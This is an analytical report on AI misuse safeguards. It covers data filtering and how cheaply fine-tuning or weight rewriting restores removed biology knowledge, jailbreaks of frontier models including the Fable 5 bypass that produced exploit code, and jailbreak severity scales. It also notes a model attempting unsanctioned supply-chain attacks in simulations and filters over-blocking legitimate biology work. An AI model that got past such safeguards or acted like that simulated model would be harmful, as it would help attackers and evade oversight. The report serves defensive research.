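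Wei and colleagues then looked for knowledge already in the filtered model. They left Evo 2 unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, the same kind of simple calculation that Anthropic uses to spot jailbreaks. The probe scored 0.159, nearly as high as the retrained model. Another probe predicted infection severity with a correlation of 0.46, though only for one kind of virus and from a few hundred examples.

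The probe results are harder to interpret than they look, because a probe learns from laboratory measurements and part of its score can come from them. As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the same procedure on an ordinary language model not trained on DNA. Evo 2 scored 52.8 percent higher than the control on mutations. The control therefore scored about 0.104, so roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score was available without a biological model. The rest probably reflects something Evo 2 learned, but that could be general biology that applies to viruses as well as to other organisms.

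The recovered ability was also slight. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of around 0.2 as "far too low for reliable malicious use". At that level, the model's ranking accounts for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in the measured ranking. They regard filtering as a useful first step and object only to relying on it alone.

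### Protein models with and without the filter

Nobody had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so BioRiskEval couldn't show how much of the lost ability had come back. ESM-2 was a weak substitute because it does worse on viral proteins than other protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, solved this by training filtered and unfiltered models from scratch. The models used ESM-2's design and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

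There was already some evidence that such filters mainly affect the knowledge they target. Leaving viral proteins out of ESM3-open's training data had made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations on those proteins but hardly any worse on others. The new study found the same pattern, and it was stronger in larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version's score for viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered version's rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On other proteins, the filtered version improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered one. Roland and colleagues, among others, had seen a similar trend in language models.

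But the average hides large differences between viruses. In the largest model, more than three-quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single family, the one the unfiltered model had learned best. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations, because a filter has little effect where the model would have learned little anyway.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, until each matched the unfiltered model of its size. They measured the computation in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). The table gives the results for predicting viral sequences, the ability that cost more to restore in the largest model. The dollar figures use the study's rate of $4 per chip-hour.

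| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

At every model size, retraining took less than 0.5% as much data as pretraining. It made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral proteins. Performance on some individual mutation tests didn't recover completely.

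Larger models needed more data to relearn the filtered knowledge. The researchers had thought they might need less, because larger models learn faster. They do, but the filter also leaves them further behind, and that effect was bigger. This supports one of the main replies in defense of filtering, which is that the data needed rises with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

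Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of restoring the filtered knowledge rose roughly in proportion to model size. If that trend continued, restoring it in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which many people could afford. The cost rose much faster between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and at that rate it would reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Either estimate could be badly wrong, because the researchers tested only a few model sizes and trained each model once. Longer training might raise the cost, because the models were trained for less time than the original ESM-2 and the filter's effect was still growing when training stopped. The researchers also tried only one kind of attack, and a cheaper one may exist.

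### The price of undoing "Deep Ignorance"

The same protein study estimates the cost of undoing the best-known filter on a language model. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that four hostile training runs took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly 8.5 chip-hours per run. The protein study rounds this up to 10 chip-hours at $5 each, or $50, and concludes that anyone with a suitable dataset and enough skill could reverse the filter for less than $100.

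"Reverse" is a little strong, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end of those runs, but a longer run would cost only a little more. The estimate also makes the earlier result look less impressive. The filter lasted more than ten times as long as previous safeguards, but those had cost next to nothing to undo.

### Why a perfect filter doesn't guarantee slow relearning

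These filters all missed some material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even a perfect filter wouldn't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Let D_H be a random sample of hazardous documents, drawn independently of the harmless ones, and let Θ be the model's weights after training. *Mutual information*, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If the filter removes every document in D_H, the training never depends on them, and therefore

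I(D_H; Θ) = 0.

In other words, nobody could learn anything from the weights about which hazardous documents were in the sample. But we can't infer from this how quickly the model would learn from those documents if someone supplied them. Someone who speaks Portuguese will get through a Spanish textbook quickly, even if they have never opened it before.

Rosati and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. A model receives a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The model's answer is a·x, where a is its only adjustable weight. Suppose that the developer releases it with a = 0, having trained it on nothing relevant. It then answers 0 to everything, and its answers reveal nothing about the right ones. Its error is

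½(a·x − x)² = ½(a − 1)²,

since x² is always 1. The slope of this error at a = 0 is −1. A training step moves a against the slope, so one step of size 1 takes it from 0 to 1, and the model is right every time. The hazardous knowledge was completely absent, but the model needed only a single step to acquire it, because everything except the last connection was already in place. In a real model, ordinary biology might do some of the same work.

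Two networks with different weights can produce exactly the same answers and still respond differently to training. Someone who holds a model's weights can therefore rewrite them in a form that learns faster, at almost no cost and without any hazardous data. Rosati and colleagues tried this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, using the same short fine-tuning attack each time. They measured accuracy on the biology questions used for training and on held-out ones.

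| Model | Questions used in training | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it do worse than the filtered one on the held-back questions, even though it had trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written.

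The table doesn't quite support that. A model can get training questions right by memorizing them, so the held-back questions are the better test of knowledge, and on those the rewritten filtered model closed only about 60 percent of the gap. The averages come from three runs each, with a spread of around five points for the rewritten models, and the attack was much shorter than the longest one in *Deep Ignorance*. Elsewhere Rosati and colleagues more carefully describe their result as a limit on "standalone certification", not on the usefulness of filtering. A developer can't promise that a model will be slow to relearn merely because the data is gone. It has to test the model against attacks, including ones that rewrite the weights first.

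### Data and skill

Eighty dollars pays for chip time for someone who already has the right data and a working training program. It doesn't cover failed attempts or the months it might take to learn how. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, therefore describes filters as a way to slow or deter attackers. Its paper *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that retraining has historically taken time and skill, and that in one test it restored only part of what Evo 2 had lost.

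The data needed to retrain protein models is currently easy to get, because most of the relevant sequences are public. It could become harder to get if governments or databases restricted access to the most dangerous sequences. In the protein study, removing certain viral families mostly affected the model's performance on those families, so the model needed examples of a family to do well on it. BioRiskEval's difficulty with distant relatives supports the same conclusion. Restricting access would still leave a small gap, since the protein models recovered some of their ability to predict viral mutations from data that the filter had allowed. For language models, an attacker needs a lot of hazardous text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to get than computing power.

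Skill may not remain a barrier for long, because coding agents can now do much of the work of training a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of whether these agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. An agent that can rebuild a tool from a description could probably also fine-tune one whose weights are public, which would leave data as the remaining barrier.

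### Making relearning slower

Developers normally have no further use for the hazardous documents they remove, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them to make the model harder to retrain. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the next word of a text more probable. DETER does this with the filtered data, but at regular intervals it also adjusts the weights to make the words of those removed documents less probable. These adjustments also damage the rest of what the model has learned, but the ordinary training between them repairs most of that damage.

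Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text a model needed to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The smallest DETER model needed 3 times as much as a model with only a filter, and the largest needed 20 times as much. For an unlearning method applied after pretraining, the multiple stayed below 1.5. Side effects were small on general text and larger on biology, the field closest to medicine.

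Even in the best result, retraining cost very little. The largest DETER model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.013 exaFLOPs by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, or four cents at the protein study's prices. The results for models with only a filter are less encouraging than the protein result. These models needed around 0.1 million tokens at every size, so the computing needed to undo the filter rose with size only because each token took more computing.

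Predicting medical prose is probably easy to learn, since a model can improve at it by picking up the style. On medical questions, the largest DETER model still scored lower than the filtered one after an attack about eight times as long. Nobody has tested the method on hazardous knowledge or on a large model. Even so, a twentyfold increase from such a simple technique suggests that developers are not close to the limit of what pretraining can do.

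Developers of open-weight models could also use GRAM, which confines each dual-use subject to a removable group of parameters, and delete the group before publishing the weights. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned such models on a small sample of the deleted subject, the models resisted relearning it about as well as filtered models did. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method. Larger models resisted better, but the fine-tuning sample stayed the same while the pretraining data grew, so the attack on them was relatively weaker.

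GRAM has a clearer advantage when the classifier misses some texts on the subjects to be removed. With half of the training data unlabeled, the GRAM model had as much knowledge of those subjects as an unfiltered model 60 percent of the way through its training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. Roland and colleagues think that once a group of parameters has specialized in a subject, unlabeled texts on that subject mostly change the same group, so deleting it also removes what the model learned from them. They still expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the ability, as they could with a filtered model.

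## How well do refusals and output filters hold against determined users?

Someone who wants dangerous help from a closed model can't retrain it, so they have to use prompts to get past its refusals and filters. Specialists have done this with every system whose safeguards the UK government has tested, but it took anywhere from minutes to many hours, depending on the developer and the subject. Even a small failure can have large consequences. In June 2026, one reported bypass led to Anthropic's newest models being suspended for almost three weeks.

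### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave Fable 5, which was for the general public, the strongest safeguards it had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch.

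Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and placed both models under export controls on June 12, three days after the launch. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

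*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and misuse them. The fear was reasonable, given what Anthropic had said about their abilities. Fable 5 differed only in its safeguards from Mythos 5, which the company had kept from the general public.

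Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. It found that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. When it asked eight other models for the one demonstration of an attack, all of them produced it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had elicited a borderline behavior that the filters blocked only as a precaution, and had used it for routine defensive work.

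This is good evidence that the reported results could do little additional harm. If an attacker can get the same help from eight other models, they gain almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for it. But it only partly addresses the government's concern. A bypass that first produces ordinary results might produce more serious ones after a month of work, and Fable 5 had much more to expose than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique revealed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. It reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but made the comparison with other models itself.

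The dispute ended with a new filter, a classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The new classifier flags more harmless programming requests than the old one. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong.

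On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, which Bove describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

The 99 percent figure describes one known technique, and a classifier should recognize a technique it was trained on. The figure therefore gives little indication of how the filter would do against an unreported technique. The speed of the repair is better evidence for output filters. Anthropic fixed the problem in under three weeks without retraining the large model, which supports Jerry Wei's argument that a developer can update an output filter as new attacks appear.

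### Which jailbreaks matter

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial slip to a complete failure. Anthropic distinguishes three levels of seriousness, which depend on what it calls a *safety margin*.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. Classifiers make mistakes, and if blocking began exactly where requests become harmful, mistakes near that point would let harmful requests through. The probably harmless requests that are blocked form a safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

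In a *minor* jailbreak, a user gets an answer that the filter should have blocked, but the request was within the safety margin or only ambiguously harmful. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, so it is of limited use to an attacker. A *universal* jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor and knew of no universal one at that time. It said that it expected people to find some narrow harmful ones and that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible.

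In July, Anthropic published more detail on how its classifiers handle cybersecurity requests, which they sort into four groups. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. For now, they should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as testing a company's defenses by breaking into its network, because Anthropic can't yet confirm who has permission to do it. They block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, and most of the safety margin is in this group. They should allow ordinary programming and maintenance.

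Finding a software flaw is high-risk dual use if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. If Anthropic's tests of the other models are right, Amazon's results were low-risk.

This rule makes sense but is hard for a classifier to apply. The classifier's input is a piece of software and a description of a flaw, and neither shows whether a rival's model could have found the same flaw. The classifier has to estimate that, presumably from how complex the problem looks. The correct answer also changes whenever another company releases a better model. A wide margin helps with this uncertainty but hurts people who need the model to secure their own software.

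### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued after the suspension that developers and governments need a common way to grade jailbreaks, since governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft one with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
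| Breadth | Works for one narrow purpose | Works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while the other two criteria describe how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem. In the July draft, a jailbreak gets a score on each of the four criteria, and the total places it on a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain goes straight to level 0, regardless of the other criteria.

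Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that led to finding the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably be at level 0.

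The scale therefore measures harm against a baseline that rises as ordinary models improve. This is sensible for a company deciding which reports to fix first, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is not urgent. It is less suited to a government concerned with the total risk from AI, because the same leak gets a lower score over time even if people can do as much damage with it as before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, although that standard becomes harder to meet each year.

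Breadth is also hard to score when a report first arrives, because the people who found the bypass may have tried it on only a few tasks. Finding out how far it extends takes more testing. The US government acted within three days of the launch. With a scoring system, officials would have known what to ask about Amazon's report, but they might not have had the answers in time.

On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The Forum's members include Anthropic and its main partners on the draft, so this looks like the next stage of the same work. It is still a proposal, and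 a shared scale won't prevent another sudden suspension unless governments also use it to decide when to intervene.

A scale is useful only if people report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 as unusually transparent. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies about it and, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, publish it. But the program pays nothing and doesn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, so a researcher who breaks their filters may have no clear way to tell them.

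### How long experts need

Companies' own tests are hard to compare because each company chooses its questions, testers and definition of success. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from many developers. It has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 and published its main results in December 2025.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Experts can evidently find attacks that leave most of a model's ability intact, which weakens a reassuring result from Anthropic's research, in which two attacks made the model much worse at science.

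The effort needed to get past safeguards has grown, at least for some systems. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older model in about 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

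A fortyfold increase in six months is impressive, but it comes from comparing only two models. The institute doesn't name them, so the increase may be due partly to one developer being more careful than the other, as well as to better filters. Seven hours is also not much time for a group planning to make a weapon. The institute cautions that it measured only whether the models complied with harmful requests. Its test didn't show that a novice could understand or use the answers.

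These hours can't be compared directly with those from Anthropic's public challenges, in which hundreds of people spent thousands of hours and very few succeeded. Most participants are much less skilled than a government specialist who attacks models for a living, so an average across all of them can make a filter look strong even if a handful could break it in a day. The most skilled attackers matter most if they share their jailbreaks, because less skilled people can then use them.

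The time needed to jailbreak the same model also varied by subject, and could be much longer for biology than for other kinds of misuse. Developers have put more effort into biology, and some filters cover only that. The institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to guard, since a filter can block more of it while refusing few legitimate requests. Cybersecurity is harder in this respect because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Coverage was uneven even within one subject, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

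Resistance to jailbreaks also varied between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this mostly to how much work each company puts into its defenses and which of its models it chooses to protect. Open-weight models were quick to break.

Greater capability alone does not seem to make models much more resistant to manipulation. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a difficult science exam and their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in exam scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may sometimes be easier to attack, if its filter is a weaker model that fails to understand what the main model understands. A developer that upgrades its model may therefore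 have to upgrade its filter as well.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a system may soon be a poor measure of its security. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and on how many attempts a developer allows before closing the account. Building such software still takes considerable skill, but people who obtain a finished version need much less.

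Even the answers that a filter is right to allow can help someone improve a model that has no filter.

### Four models, one test

By the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably with requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes the difference between the models' safeguards as hundredfold.

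This group of testers didn't break Fable 5 in July, which gives some support to Anthropic's account of June but doesn't show that others would fail. The other result is more worrying. Breaking a weakly guarded commercial model cost about the same order of magnitude as training filtered knowledge back into the small models from *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker with a choice would try a leading commercial service first, because breaking it gives them help from one of the best models available, while retraining leaves them with a small and not very capable one.

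Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, based entirely on defenses that other developers already use in their products. Companies with weak filters therefore don't need to wait for new research, but they would have to pay for extra computing and accept more complaints about blocked requests.

More recent results come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions and uses the attacks from them in its own tests. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break the model's safeguards. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which the tracker lists under November 18, 2026, failed in 5.7 percent of attempts on chemical weapons and 6.2 percent on biological ones. Those on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, listed a day earlier, failed in 1.4 percent of attempts on chemical weapons.

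Such percentages look small until we consider repeated attempts. If each attempt breaks the safeguards with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5.7 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 12 attempts, compared with about 50 if 1.4 percent succeed. A developer that watches for repeated suspicious requests has many more opportunities to notice 50 attempts than 12. Without such monitoring, someone with a supply of suitable attacks could make either number of attempts in an afternoon. But one successful attempt isn't a universal jailbreak, and a person planning a weapon would need many answers.

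The two rankings can't show a trend because they cover different models and measure different things. But both support the AI Security Institute's conclusion that safeguards vary greatly among companies with similarly advanced models. Determined users can switch to a less guarded service, so the best-guarded one is a poor measure of what they can get.

Independent testing also depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company, and noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The reports can't have been true of every model, because three days later the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests of that OpenAI model from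 before its public release. The institute turned off the cybersecurity classifiers for those tests to see what the model would attempt on its own, so the published results don't measure how well its filters resist an attacker.

### When nobody turned the filter on

The results of all these tests apply only when the filter is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not check any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

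The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which disabled two layers of defence, or two slices in Sharma and colleagues' Swiss cheese comparison. It stopped the classifiers from blocking answers, and it stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges or sending them to reviewers. Anthropic could therefore find out what had happened only by going back to the original transcripts.

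Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate prepared answers. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with harmful intentions could probably have gotten hired, most easily for a job trying to break the models. The 2025 results on how many hours it takes to defeat the classifiers would have been irrelevant to such a person.

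Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those 11 months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate tests of the models' safety. Finding only 62 such transcripts among 133 million exchanges is decent evidence that large-scale misuse didn't occur. It is weaker evidence about a single careful person, because someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions might never send a message that seems harmful.

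The episode also shows that the strength of a model's safeguards depends heavily on how people reach the model. The AI Security Institute had warned in 2025 that access without some of the usual safeguards could create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A large developer offers its models through many routes, including its own app, other companies' cloud services and internal tools. A bypass on any of these is as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak of the public service, and probably takes less skill if the attacker can get a job at a vendor.

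### The pause on new releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because, he said, its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some launches will come later than planned. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

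Some news coverage confused this pause with another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. This doesn't affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The release pause is specifically due to the state of the classifiers and lasts until they improve.

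The pause is notable because few companies have invested as much in output filters as Anthropic. The June repair was quick, but blocking one known technique is a smaller job than raising the whole filter to a higher standard, which Anthropic evidently couldn't do before its next models were ready. Critics of relying on filters can fairly cite this as a sign that models may improve faster than their filters.

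Anthropic kept its current models on sale, and Amodei's statement concerns more capable ones, so the pause doesn't show that the existing filters have failed. A filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one. If a new model could help an attacker cause ten times as much harm, the filter would have to let through a tenth as many harmful answers to keep the expected harm the same. The pause doesn't suggest that this higher standard is out of reach, but in his statement Amodei doesn't give a figure for it or say whether biology or cybersecurity is the main difficulty.

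Holding back a finished product usually costs money, which makes the admission more credible than a promise to be careful. But the cost to Anthropic is hard to judge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic was also facing strong criticism from AI safety researchers at the time. Amodei hopes that other developers will follow the example. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread when companies compete for staff and customers who value them. Until other developers follow, the pause restricts only Anthropic's models, and an attacker can still turn to a rival with weaker filters.

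## What filters cost legitimate users

A stricter output filter blocks more people who mean no harm. Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter's flags are nearly all false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest, close to the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged in their trial.

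| | Requests | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | 0.05% | about 5,000 |

Only about one flag in 530 is right. In general, if a fraction *r* of requests is dangerous, and the filter flags a share *s* of the dangerous ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

When *r* is this small, catching more of the dangerous requests hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. A filter that caught all ten would still be right only once in about 500 flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would help much more, raising the share to about one in 54. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

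In the example, the filter raises about 526 false alarms for each dangerous request it stops. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, people lose about 88 hours in total. Stopping the request is worth that time if it would have advanced a biological weapon, but not if any textbook has the answer. A developer considering a wider filter can usefully compare the extra dangerous requests it would catch with the extra false alarms it would raise.

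The average also doesn't show how false alarms are distributed among users. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10 million requests concern biology and that all the false alarms fall on those. The filter then wrongly flags about 5 percent of biology requests and none of the others. Most users would never notice it, but a biologist who sends 20 biology requests a day would have about one wrongly flagged each day.

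### Fable 5's biology filter

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a much broader filter than the one in this example. The filter switched most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved such a switch, which it calls a *fallback*, counting all the subjects its filters covered. The share must have been far higher for biologists, because the company later said it had deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

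The filter blocked people's questions about their symptoms, lab results and biology homework. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a less obvious false alarm. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how much of each RNA molecule a sample contains, and wanted help rewriting it in another programming language. The filter immediately rejected the detailed request and gave the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. The request was for programming work, but it presumably contained a lot of genetics vocabulary. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs, mostly with the help of Opus models.

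Earlier Anthropic filters had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it expanded them because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a component of gene therapies, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

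Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to block so much at first. Harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic expected many false positives but preferred them to the risk of a catastrophe. The alternative was to hold back the model for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the filter, which would have made programmers and everyone else wait too.

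The fallback to Opus strengthens this defense, because biologists would have been using Opus anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5. A false alarm mostly left them where they had been before the launch, though it still lost them time and put them behind colleagues in other fields. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred the hypotheses of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time.

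### What changed in August and what didn't

Anthropic announced a revised filter on August 7. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. If people asked the same mix of questions before and after, Anthropic later decided the model could answer at least that share of the requests the first filter blocked. The announcement doesn't include a figure for how many dangerous requests the looser filter misses.

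Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company also kept a safety margin.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on September 1, describes the 85 percent more narrowly, as the drop in false alarms on basic biology and medical questions. Requests related to life sciences research and development still went to Opus. So the revision helped patients, students and doctors a great deal, but protein designers may have noticed little difference.

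Fable 5.1 loosened the cybersecurity filter as well. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session, partly because the model could now look for flaws in software. The filter still redirected requests to exploit those flaws or to test a network's defenses by breaking in.

Anthropic also published one of the few direct measurements of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1, running with its usual safeguards, scored 55.8 percent. Most of the five-point gap probably comes from tasks that the filters redirected to a weaker model, although some could be chance.

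Anthropic then extended the biology restrictions to a cheaper model. Opus 5.5, released on September 22, has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a biologist who wants to avoid the filter has to use an older model. This will probably keep happening as cheaper models improve and reach the level at which the developer wants a strict filter. The best model without one would then fall further behind the leading model.

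Fable 5.2 followed in November and keeps strong biology safeguards. Biomedical researchers who need more than it allows can apply for access to Mythos through a program that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "recently expanded."

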